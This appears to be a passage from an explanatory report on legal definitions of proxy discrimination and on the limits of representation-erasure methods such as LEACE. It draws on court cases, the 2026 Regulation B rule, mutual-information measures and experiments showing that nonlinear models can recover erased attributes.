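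Researchers who build fairness methods now make similar choices. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, found that racial categories varied across papers in the field and that researchers rarely justified their choices.

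## When the law treats a neutral feature as a proxy

After choosing which trait an eraser should target, an organisation must decide which other features are proxies for it, because the law may also restrict their use. Courts, regulators and scholars define a proxy differently, and an eraser that satisfies one definition can fail another. Hellman sorts the definitions into three families, based on statistics, history and the decision-maker's intentions, and tests each on the same hypothetical cases.

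### Three definitions and two test cases

In one hypothetical case, the law bars life insurers from using genetic information, and an insurer's algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. (The main US statute on genetic information covers health insurers and employers, and state rules for life insurers vary.) In the other case, a bank's algorithm uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan. The algorithm has never received data on race, but it turns down a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. Hellman calls this unintentional redlining, after the older practice of refusing to lend in mainly Black neighbourhoods.

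*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) proposes one of the statistical definitions. A neutral practice is a proxy when it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of that disproportionate harm. An analyst can test this by adding the protected trait to the model and checking whether the feature still predicts the outcome.

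Suppose the insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 carry the gene. Carriers have a 40% chance of making a claim and everyone else has a 10% chance, whether or not they belong to the group. If the group contains 60 carriers and 40 other people, 28% of its members will claim, compared with 11% of non-members. Membership therefore predicts claims, but only as a proxy for the gene, because it adds no information once the insurer knows who the carriers are.

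The bank's postcodes give a less clear result. Suppose it has 500 borrowers in the north of a city and 500 in the south:

| | North: borrowers | North: default rate | South: borrowers | South: default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 5% | 100 | 15% |
| Black | 100 | 10% | 400 | 20% |
| All | 500 | 6% | 500 | 19% |

Living in the south adds 13 percentage points to the predicted risk if the bank ignores race, and 10 points if it compares borrowers of the same race. Most of the postcode's predictive power therefore has nothing to do with race, and might come from differences in wealth. Under the statistical account, as Hellman reads it, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because of the trait. The postcode would then not be a proxy, which Hellman considers a failure of the account.

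This reading is stricter than Prince and Schwarcz's definition, which requires only that a feature's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its disparate impact. The remaining 3 points could meet that requirement. Prince and Schwarcz also require that permitted data cannot capture the same information more directly. If the 3 points vanished once the bank added income to its model, race would have been predicting default only as a substitute for income, and the postcode would not be a proxy for race. Whether the postcode counts as a proxy can therefore depend on the other data in the model, even if the postcode and the borrowers stay the same.

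The test also separates proxies from features that are merely correlated with a trait. In Prince and Schwarcz's version of the insurance case, the Facebook group campaigns for African Americans to get better access to testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership is closely tied to race, but Prince and Schwarcz think it would probably predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race. They therefore treat it as a proxy for genetic information and not for race, even though mainly Black customers would pay the higher prices.

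Historical definitions depend on why the feature and the trait are connected. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson holds that a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against a protected group. Postcodes qualify if past discrimination helped to determine who lives where. Johnson doesn't require a present correlation between the feature and the trait. But the support group probably isn't a proxy under this definition, since people with a genetic disease would want to meet one another even in a society that had never mistreated them.

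The intentional definition comes from US constitutional law. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a woman challenged a state law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil-service jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that the law would be sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted the preference "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. Knowing that a rule will exclude women is not enough. Under this definition, neither of Hellman's cases contains a proxy, because the insurer and the bank wanted only accurate predictions.

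*Feeney* concerned the Constitution, which binds governments. Some statutes go further and prohibit an unjustified disparate impact even without proof of intent, as the Supreme Court held in *Griggs*. The distinction matters for people whom software has rejected. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* describes the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, who applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none. A court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but his disparate impact claims are still pending.

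### Why Hellman rejects a single definition

Hellman thinks each family captures one ordinary meaning of "proxy", and that nobody can show that any of them is the true one. The word has other meanings outside discrimination law. If a club member signs a form that lets a friend vote in her place, the friend is her proxy even if the two often disagree. In discrimination cases, people usually want to know whether to treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the trait.

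Whether a neutral feature counts as a proxy depends partly on what discrimination is. Suppose an employer sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring decisions but unconsciously rates a Black candidate's application lower. This employer has discriminated by race if discrimination means that race caused the worse treatment, but not if it means acting for a racial reason. Only the intentional definition of a proxy fits the view that discrimination depends on reasons. A machine-learning model has no reasons of its own, so on that view it would almost never use a proxy unless somebody told it to. All three families of definitions fit the causal view, which Hellman holds.

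Whether a feature counts as a proxy also depends on why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman argues that sorting people by race or sex is more likely to demean them than sorting them by, for example, the first letter of their surname. On this account, a feature is a proxy if the protected trait is among its causes and using the feature expresses something similar to sorting by the trait itself. Attendance at Wellesley is a proxy for sex because people know Wellesley as a women's college. Postcodes are a less clear case, but Hellman thinks it plausible that they are a proxy for race because the public remembers redlining. Being the first in one's family to go to college is not a proxy for race, even if a university favours such applicants in order to admit more Black and Latino students.

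Hellman's approach also makes it less important whether a feature is a proxy for a trait or part of it, since the law would usually treat the two alike. The approach is harder to apply to representations, because a weighted sum of unlabelled numbers has no public meaning that could demean anybody. Such a sum might predict sex almost perfectly and still not count as a proxy on Hellman's account, although it could exclude women far more thoroughly than a rule against Wellesley graduates.

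### Measuring information about the trait

A plaintiff challenging a model with a hundred inputs may be unable to show that any one of them caused a disparity, since it can result from all of them together. Swisher's essay, published by the *Stanford Law Review*, avoids this difficulty by measuring how much a system's output reveals about a protected trait. Swisher would presume an algorithmic classification to be discriminatory if its mutual information with the trait exceeded a legal limit.

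Mutual information is the average amount that learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a trait X and an output Y,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

summed over every combination of values. It is 0 when the two are independent. If the trait divides people into two equal groups, it is 1 bit when the output reveals everyone's group.

Swisher's example is a hiring model that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information between race and recommendation is 0.278 bits, well above an illustrative limit of 0.1. Unlike correlation, mutual information also detects nonlinear relationships. In the earlier example where half the men score 40, half score 60 and every woman scores 50, the correlation between score and sex is zero, but everyone's sex can be inferred from their score, so the mutual information is a full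 bit.

The weakness of the proposal is the limit. Swisher compares it to the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a hiring practice as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. The two can give very different results:

| Applicants selected | Ratio of selection rates | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 500 white, 100 of 500 Black | 0.25 | 0.278 bits |
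| 300 of 500 men, 150 of 500 women (the certificate rule) | 0.50 | 0.067 bits |
| 10 of 500 white, 0 of 500 Black | 0 | 0.010 bits |

All three rows fail the four-fifths rule, but only the top one exceeds 0.1 bits. An employer that hired ten people, all of them white, from a thousand applicants would be far below the limit, because mutual information is an average over all applicants and the 990 rejections give almost no information about race. Swisher suggests dividing by the uncertainty about the trait to put different systems on a common scale, but with two equal groups that means dividing by 1, so the result stays the same. A regulator could set a lower limit, and Swisher expects the figure to change with experience, but the limit would still need to vary with how selective the employer is.

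Swisher also expects that organisations could usually calculate the measure from data they already hold, but they can do so only if the data include each person's race or sex. Many lenders don't have this information, and US credit regulations limit its collection, according to the CFPB's official summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*.

Swisher presents mutual information as a measure of proxy discrimination, not of fairness in general. A limit on mutual information does not automatically exempt legitimate features. An organisation that exceeded the limit would have to show a compelling interest and prove that no less discriminatory design would serve the same purpose.

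### Regulation B and the end of the effects test

US credit law has recently moved in the opposite direction, towards intent. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. From 1977 the regulation recognised an "effects test". A practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful whatever the lender intended, unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. Borrowers who objected to the use of postcodes had to show only this effect, not that postcodes were a proxy for race, and the lender then had to justify the practice.

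On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule removing the test, effective 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule, sets out the new wording. Under the revised official commentary, the Act does not prohibit neutral practices, except for neutral criteria that function as proxies for protected characteristics and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those characteristics. Hellman quotes almost the same words from a memorandum that Attorney General Pam Bondi sent to federal agencies in July 2025 as guidance for recipients of federal funds.

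Two banks could therefore use identical models with different legal results. Choosing postcodes to exclude Black borrowers would break the rule, but using the same postcodes because an algorithm had selected them for accuracy would not. If courts understand intention as the Supreme Court did in *Feeney*, the second bank could keep using the postcodes even after discovering their effect on Black borrowers. Because the rule refers to "advantaging", a lender that counted rental payments, as Gillis suggested, specifically to approve more Black applicants might be more exposed than one that never considered race.

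The CFPB defends the change as the best reading of the statute. The Supreme Court has held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to the actor's state of mind. The Fair Housing Act, for instance, forbids landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, which the bureau reads as referring to motive. The bureau also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider protected traits when designing their policies.

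Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Some critics pointed out that the *Griggs* judgment itself used the phrase "on the basis of". Others noted that punitive damages under the credit statute depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replied that this could refer to degrees of intent. A section of the Fair Housing Act on property loans is a harder precedent for the bureau. Like the credit statute, it has no language about effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The bureau distinguishes it by pointing to a neighbouring exemption for appraisers, which would have no purpose if the section covered only intentional discrimination.

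Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, so a decision is unlikely before then. The case will probably reach the Supreme Court eventually, according to the blog. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts. NCLC, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

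Despite the rule, mortgage applicants can still bring claims about unintentional effects under the Fair Housing Act, although other federal agencies are also retreating from disparate impact. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws of their own.

### California's correlation standard

California defines a proxy without mentioning intent. Its employment rules on automated decision systems, in force since 1 October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", meaning the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The rules prohibit an employer from using an automated system or selection criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates on a protected basis. Using a proxy is not unlawful in itself, and the employer may still raise any available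 defence.

The definition gives no figure for "closely", and a correlation coefficient can rank features in a surprising order. In the examples, the correlation with sex is 0.30 for the certificate but only 0.23 for the women's college. A threshold of 0.25 would therefore count the certificate as a proxy for sex but not the college. The college's coefficient is low because most women went elsewhere, even though everyone who attended it is a woman. Mutual information gives the same order, at 0.067 bits for the certificate and 0.052 for the college.

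A court doesn't have to interpret "closely correlated" as a correlation coefficient. It could look at who Wellesley's graduates are and easily classify a Wellesley degree as a proxy for sex. But an engineer searching thousands of features for proxies has to choose a measure, and the most common one, the correlation coefficient, would miss this case.

### Criteria bound to a trait in European and UK law

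European and UK courts sometimes treat a neutral criterion as so closely tied to a protected trait that using it is direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify than indirect discrimination.

In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a pregnant applicant because its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. The European Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused work because of pregnancy. The ruling applied even though all the other candidates were women and the employer's motive was financial. Pregnancy resembles the women's college in the example above. Few female applicants are pregnant at any one time, so pregnancy's correlation with sex is low, but a rule against pregnant applicants can exclude only women.

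*James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) concerned a swimming pool that gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and only he had to pay. The House of Lords decided by three votes to two that the council had directly discriminated against him, because he would have got in free if he had been a woman. The council's aim of helping pensioners was no defence. Pension status predicts sex perfectly between the ages of 60 and 64, although it is a weak predictor across all swimmers. An engineer would discover the perfect correlation only by comparing people of the same age.

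*CHEZ* (2015) fits less closely because the Court of Justice did not hold that living in a mainly Roma district was inseparable from being Roma. To prevent tampering, a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in such a district, but under two metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she could not read hers. The Court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents, and left that question to the Bulgarian court. Relevant evidence included the company's stated belief that Roma people did most of the tampering. If there was no such reason, the practice could still be indirect discrimination.

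In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues apply this line of cases to algorithms. They argue that a claimant should have to show both that a feature is inextricably linked to the trait, which they call proxy capacity, and that the system uses that feature. The second requirement rules out many cases in which a probe can detect the trait. In Kim and colleagues' X-ray study, for example, diagnosis barely depended on the linear signal for sex.

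Even under the European approach, a preference like the one in *Feeney* would probably count only as indirect discrimination because some women are veterans, and the state could try to justify it. Most of the features that a model combines to predict sex are far less exclusive to one sex than military service was in 1979. A weighted sum of them might still separate men from women almost perfectly, but it is unclear whether a court would treat using it as direct discrimination.

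### What each definition would require of an eraser

An eraser can help with a legal definition of a proxy only if the definition depends on something measurable in the data, such as correlation. Linear guardedness reduces correlation with the protected attribute to zero for every number in the representation and every weighted sum of those numbers. But California's definition also covers categories, and an employer can create a category by applying a cut-off. In the example with scores of 40, 50 and 60, the score is linearly guarded, but the category "above 55" has a correlation of 0.58 with sex.

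A definition based on information corresponds to full independence, or zero mutual information. Nothing computed from a representation can contain more information about the attribute than the representation does, so an eraser that achieved full independence would keep every later classification within Swisher's limit. If that limit is above zero, the organisation could instead keep the representation's information about the attribute below it, or check only the decisions.

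Prince and Schwarcz's account requires a test that holds the protected attribute constant and checks whether the feature still predicts the outcome, whereas the test behind TC-LEACE, from He and colleagues, holds the legitimate feature constant and checks whether the representation still reveals the attribute. In the redlining example, the postcode still predicts default among borrowers of the same race, so it would pass a strict version of Prince and Schwarcz's test. If repayment were the legitimate feature, TC-LEACE would delete the postcode, because 78% of the Black borrowers who repaid live in the south, compared with only 18% of the white ones. Averaging the attribute out of a prediction comes closer to what Prince and Schwarcz want, because it would keep the 10 points that the postcode adds within each race and drop the other 3. Prince and Schwarcz's test also needs a known outcome,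 so a hospital that publishes embeddings for unspecified uses couldn't run it.

For criteria bound to a trait, it matters whether a reader can pick out a set of people who all belong to one group. Full independence prevents this, but the women's college example showed that linear guardedness does not.

An eraser cannot target intent or history, because different intents or histories can produce the same representations and data. The two banks with identical models have identical representations and differ only in their employees' reasons. Similarly, two cities could have the same table of races, postcodes and default rates, one because banks once refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods and the other because recent immigrants settled near relatives. Johnson's account would treat the postcode as a proxy in the first city and probably not in the second.

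| What makes a feature a proxy | Source | Property an eraser would need |
|---|---|---|
| It is closely correlated with the trait | California's employment rules | Linear guardedness, though categories made with a cut-off can still be correlated |
| It carries information about the trait | Swisher | Full independence for a limit of zero; less for a higher limit |
| It predicts the outcome only through the trait | Prince and Schwarcz, as Hellman reads them | A conditional test: what remains must predict the outcome among people with the same attribute |
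| It is bound to the trait | *Dekker* and *James v Eastleigh* | No reader can pick out a set of people from one group only; full independence is sufficient and linear guardedness is not |
| Someone chose it because of the trait | *Feeney*; Regulation B since July 2026, for criteria that also function as proxies | None |
| Past discrimination explains its link to the trait | Johnson | None |
| Using it expresses much the same as using the trait | Hellman | None |

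## Whether nonlinear models recover what linear erasure removed

LEACE provides only one of the properties in that table, linear guardedness, so the representations of men and women can still differ in ways that averages don't show. In most experiments, a small neural network trained on the erased representations could still predict the attribute well. Whether this matters depends on who trains the network and for what purpose.

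### How equal averages can hide an attribute

Suppose two entries in a representation record whether an applicant lists a sport and whether they list voluntary work, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Men list both or neither, while women list exactly one.

| Sport (x) | Voluntary work (y) | Applicants | Do the entries differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 men | No |
| 1 | 1 | 250 men | No |
| 1 | 0 | 250 women | Yes |
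| 0 | 1 | 250 women | Yes |

Sex here is the exclusive-or of the two entries, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Half the men and half the women list a sport, and half of each group list voluntary work, so neither entry alone gives any information about sex. Every weighted sum of the two has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The averages for men and women already match, as they did for the four people assigned to four jobs, so LEACE would change nothing.

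A neural network with two hidden units can predict everybody's sex from the same entries. The first unit outputs x + y. The second outputs x + y − 1, or zero if that is negative. The network then subtracts twice the second from the first:

(x + y) − 2 max(0, x + y − 1).

This gives 0 for applicants who list neither activity, 1 for those who list one, and 2 − 2 = 0 for those who list both, so every woman gets 1 and every man gets 0. The second unit makes this possible by staying at zero until both entries are 1, which no weighted sum of the entries can do.

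Real representations are unlikely to contain such a clean pattern, but they can contain many weaker ones. A representation of 768 numbers has 768 averages for LEACE to equalise. It also has 294,528 pairs of numbers, and representations of men and women can differ in how often both numbers in a pair are high together. Many small differences of this kind can add up, much as weak correlations do in a browsing history.

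### Early evidence from tweets and word vectors

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave an early warning about adversarial training in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a neural network to turn tweets into vectors for a simple task, such as telling positive tweets from negative ones. They also trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the author's race from the vectors, while training the first network to make those predictions fail. The race labels were estimated from dialect and location. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the adversary's final accuracy was about the same.

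Elazar and Goldberg then froze the vectors and trained a new network with the same design as the adversary. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy on the same tweets and 59.7% on new ones, compared with 64.5% when they had used no adversary. With other tasks and attributes, including gender and age, new networks reached 57.3% to 63.1%. Using larger adversaries or several at once sometimes helped, but never removed the information completely. These results come from training against a nonlinear adversary rather than from linear erasure, but they show that one trained model's failure to find an attribute is poor evidence that another will fail too.

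Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) examined two sets of supposedly debiased word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the first by removing a gender direction. Zhao and colleagues had trained the second to concentrate gender in a single number, which users could then drop. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and grouped their vectors into two clusters by distance, without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias in 92.5% of cases for the first set and 85.6% for the second. Removing a direction had barely changed which words were close together, so "nurse" was still near "receptionist" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg worried that a résumé classifier could learn from such words to favour men.

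This result is weaker evidence of nonlinear recovery than it may seem. The algorithm assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, which draws a flat boundary between them, so a linear classifier could have produced the same split. The debiasing methods had left too much of the linear information in place.

INLP provides a better test because it keeps removing directions until linear classifiers fail. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues found that after 35 rounds the clusters no longer matched gender. A small neural network could still predict gender with 85.0% accuracy, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, the nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors. An auditor who tried only the support vector machine would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

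A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two vectors. It lets a linear method use extra features computed from the original numbers, such as their products. In the example of sport and voluntary work, adding the product xy makes the problem linear, because x + y − 2xy is 1 for women and 0 for men. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to erase gender from these extra features in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. They deleted one direction from a kernel's features, trained a network to turn the result back into ordinary word vectors, and tested whether various classifiers could recover gender from those vectors. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel they tried predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy.

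| Classifier used to recover gender | Accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|
| Same kernel and settings as the eraser | 49–75% |
| Linear | 54–65% |
| Polynomial kernel, fixed settings | 98% |
| Gaussian kernel, fixed settings | 93–96% |
| Laplace kernel, fixed settings | 89–94% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97% |

The ranges cover the different kernels used for erasure. Erasure that protected against one kernel mostly did not protect against others, or even against the same kernel with different settings. No choice of kernel made any real difference to the neural network.

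Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that deleting a direction from a kernel's features protects only against models that are linear in those features. An attribute can survive in nonlinear combinations of the new features, just as it can in nonlinear combinations of the original numbers. They test several nonlinear models and report the most accurate one. Their eraser is designed to match whole distributions across groups, not only averages, as are those of Saillenfest and Lemberger and of Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

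### The face-photograph experiment

He and colleagues measured how well nonlinear models could recover an attribute after LEACE. They used CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people with labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling. Each test used one attribute as the authorised task and another as the attribute to hide. They chose 100 pairs in advance and kept the 85 that had enough photographs of every combination of the two attributes. Four general-purpose image models turned each photograph into 768 numbers.

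As in the X-ray test, they used separate groups of people to fit LEACE, train the attackers and test them.

| Model predicting the hidden attribute after LEACE | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear attacker | New people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network | New people | 0.863–0.903 |

The ranges cover the four image models, and each figure is an average over the 85 pairs. Most pairs were only weakly associated, and the task label alone would predict the hidden attribute at about 0.55 on average, so the neural networks were using information in the photographs beyond that label. Among photographs with the same task label, the attackers kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of their original advantage over guessing after LEACE was applied.

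The first figure would have been 0.5 whatever else the embeddings contained. As explained earlier, no weights can beat a constant guess on the fitting data, so a fully trained probe gives everybody there the same score. The exclusive-or data would pass this check even though they reveal everyone's sex. An eraser fitted on only ten people would also pass, however badly it worked on anyone else. A different result could reveal a bug or a probe that hadn't finished training, but the check provides no evidence about leakage because a correctly fitted eraser cannot fail it.

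The check does not even cover every linear score. Suppose three men score 0, 0 and 3, and three women each score 1. Both groups average 1, but the woman scores higher in two thirds of the possible man-woman pairs.

Linear attackers succeed slightly on new people at least partly because of sampling error, since LEACE equalises the averages only of the people used to fit it. He et al. show that the squared difference between the averages of new people is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the size of the fitting sample. Fitting LEACE on more data would therefore bring the linear figure closer to 0.5, but it would not remove the nonlinear patterns.

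The CelebA attributes are mostly visible in a face and are not sensitive in themselves, so the experiment cannot show how much a network would recover about race from a résumé. Recovery was less complete for the chest tubes discussed earlier. With two other image models, neural networks scored 0.723 and 0.731 when predicting the presence of a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Recovering an attribute and using it

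The neural network's score is the relevant one if an outsider wants to infer the attribute. In the hospital example, a recipient could look up the treatment history of its own patients, use those patients as training data, and predict the history of everyone else in the release. The recipient would not be limited to linear models, and small neural networks take little compute to train.

A deployed résumé classifier, by contrast, is trained to predict something like job performance or past hiring decisions, and the training makes it compute sex only if that reduces its errors. Suppose the managers in the example of sport and voluntary work had offered jobs to half of the men and half of the women, regardless of their activities. Computing sex would not reduce the errors of a network trained on those decisions.

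Now suppose the managers offered jobs to 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A linear model would still predict 50% for everybody, because no weighted sum of its inputs would improve the prediction. Even after LEACE, the small neural network would predict 60% for men and 40% for women, and an employer who accepted everyone above 50% would accept all the men and none of the women. Rebuilding the attribute helps a model predict biased past decisions, and a nonlinear model can rebuild it.

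Elazar and Goldberg inferred from the leakage they found that text classifiers "likely condition on" demographic attributes. They later co-wrote *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which rejects this kind of inference. The team used INLP to delete grammatical properties from the internal vectors of the language model BERT, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

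| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest answer) | Word prediction, original | After random deletion | After deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe could easily detect the start of a phrase, but deleting this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deletion worsened the predictions, although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

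The method can overstate or understate a property's importance. INLP may delete other useful information along with the property, as Kumar and colleagues found. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the property's correct labels back to the model and retraining its last layer, which restored the accuracy for most properties. INLP also leaves nonlinear traces of the property, so a model with further nonlinear layers could still use a property that seemed unimportant.

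The kernel experiments also show that a bias can shrink while the attribute remains recoverable. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues measured how closely male and female names were associated with words for the sciences and the arts. The association score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 after erasure, but a neural network could still predict gender with 97% accuracy. Linear erasure reduced the score as much as the nonlinear versions did.

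In the chest X-ray study, He and colleagues tested how well a pneumothorax classifier's scores predicted whether a patient had a tube. Before erasure, a linear classifier's scores gave an AUROC of 0.909, above the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, which suggests that it was using tubes as a shortcut. After LEACE, the AUROC was 0.569 for a linear classifier and 0.880 for a neural network. The network therefore recovered most of the association that LEACE had hidden from linear classifiers, even though it was trained only to detect pneumothorax. This doesn't establish that the network detected tubes, because accurate diagnoses alone could produce a similar AUROC.

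### How to test a deployed model

To show that a model rebuilds an attribute, an auditor has to find the attribute inside the model and show that it changes decisions. This follows from Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use, which requires an intermediate computation that is strongly associated with the attribute and influences the output. The attribute and the intermediate value must each predict the other. Otherwise, a whole résumé would count as a proxy whenever someone could infer sex from it.

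Datta and colleagues illustrate the definition with two banks that use postcodes. The first lends in postcodes that, taken together, have no association with race. It could have inferred race from the postcodes but didn't, so this is not proxy use. The second infers race from postcodes to favour white applicants, then hides this by also offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing. This is proxy use because an intermediate step is associated with race, even though the bank's final offers are not.

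*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) gives the measure of influence from this earlier work:

influence = Pr[Ŷ(X) ≠ Ŷ′(X, P(X′))].

Here X is one applicant, X′ is another chosen at random, and P is the intermediate value. Ŷ is the model's normal decision, and Ŷ′ is its decision when P comes from the other applicant and everything else stays the same. The influence of P is the share of decisions that change.

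An auditor could apply this to a neural network trained on LEACE-erased résumés:

1. Run the network on applicants whose sex the auditor knows, and look for an internal value that predicts sex much better than a linear reader of the erased résumés can.
2. Replace that value with another applicant's and count how many decisions change.
3. Repeat the replacement with random internal values, to find out how much any such interference changes decisions.

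In the example with 60% and 40% hiring rates, the internal value is sex. A randomly chosen replacement comes from the other sex half the time, so half the decisions change. If the managers had hired men and women equally, the same replacement would change no decisions, even though an outsider could still recover everyone's sex from the résumés.

Entanglement complicates the test. An internal value that records the certificate from the earlier hiring example predicts sex at 0.65, but it also properly affects decisions. The auditor can account for this by swapping values only between people with the same certificate status. If swaps between a man and a woman then change more decisions than swaps between two people of the same sex, the value is affecting decisions through a difference between men and women that the certificate does not explain.

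All of this requires access to the network's internal values, which an employer that buys scores from a software company may not have. Without that access, an auditor can only compare inputs and decisions, and a simple comparison of approval rates would not reveal the bank's disguised use of race.

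## Whether full removal is possible without losing the legitimate feature

If the representation were fully independent of the protected attribute, no model could recover the attribute from it, and auditors would not need those tests. Giving everyone the same representation would achieve this easily, but keeping a legitimate feature that is entangled with the attribute is hard. Some of that feature must be lost, and how much depends on the strength of the association, the model that produced the representation and the erasure method.

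### How many bits can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures the loss with mutual information, I, and entropy, H, which is the average uncertainty about a value in bits. Let X be the original representation, R the erased one and Z the protected attribute. If R is fully independent of Z, then

I(R; X) ≤ H(X | Z).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about the representation once the attribute is known. An erased representation that contains no information about sex can only contain information about things that vary among men or among women.

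The proof assumes that the eraser takes only the representation as input, without a separate label for the attribute. It also assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that they outnumber the groups, and that no representation occurs in two groups. The last assumption means that everyone's sex can be determined from the original representation, which is nearly true of the unedited master's applications studied by Isley and colleagues.

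In the certificate example, 45% of applicants hold the certificate, so its entropy is 0.993 bits. Given the applicant's sex, the entropy is 0.971 bits for men and 0.881 for women, averaging 0.926. Full removal therefore seems to lose only 0.067 bits, about 7% of the information.

The cost to an employer can be much larger. Suppose each record contains only the applicant's sex and certificate status. An eraser could replace the records with three codes, choosing at random among people of the same sex and status where it has to split them:

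| Code | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 holders | 150 holders |
| 2 | 150 holders | 150 non-holders |
| 3 | 200 non-holders | 200 non-holders |

Every code goes to equal numbers of men and women, so it reveals nothing about sex. Anyone who knows both the code and the applicant's sex can work out the certificate status, so the codes retain the full 0.926 bits. (The paper treats the limit as out of reach unless one group's probabilities are a rearrangement of the other's, which 60/40 and 30/70 are not, but random assignment does reach it here.)

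The employer, however, sees only the code. It cannot tell the 150 holders with code 2 from the 150 non-holders with code 2, so it will misjudge at least 150 of the 1,000 applicants. If it accepts codes 1 and 2, half the women it accepts lack the certificate, and if it accepts only code 1, it rejects half the qualified men. Part of the surviving information is useful only to someone who knows the applicant's sex, and without that knowledge the code provides 0.693 bits about the certificate.

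The result also depends on the eraser being able to distinguish men from women. If the record contained only the certificate, male and female holders would look identical, so the eraser would have to treat them alike. Its output could then be independent of sex only if it were unrelated to the certificate, and no information would survive. This case violates the paper's assumptions because both groups share the same two representations.

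An eraser reveals at least one bit about the attribute for every bit it keeps above the limit, H(X | Z), a result the paper takes from earlier work on privacy. An eraser that kept the certificate intact would keep 0.993 bits and so reveal at least 0.067 bits about sex, which is exactly what the certificate reveals.

### Errors when the groups differ

A second limit is stated in wrong decisions. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, consider any classifier that gives a positive prediction to the same share of both groups, as every classifier must if its input is fully independent of the attribute. They proved that

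error rate for men + error rate for women ≥ difference between the groups' true rates.

Suppose the classifier labels the same share q of men and women as certificate holders. Since 60% of the men and 30% of the women are holders, its error rate must be at least |0.6 − q| for men and |0.3 − q| for women. These two bounds add up to at least 0.30 whatever q is, so at least one group has an error rate of at least 15%. The three codes achieve this minimum, and no eraser that removes sex completely could do better.

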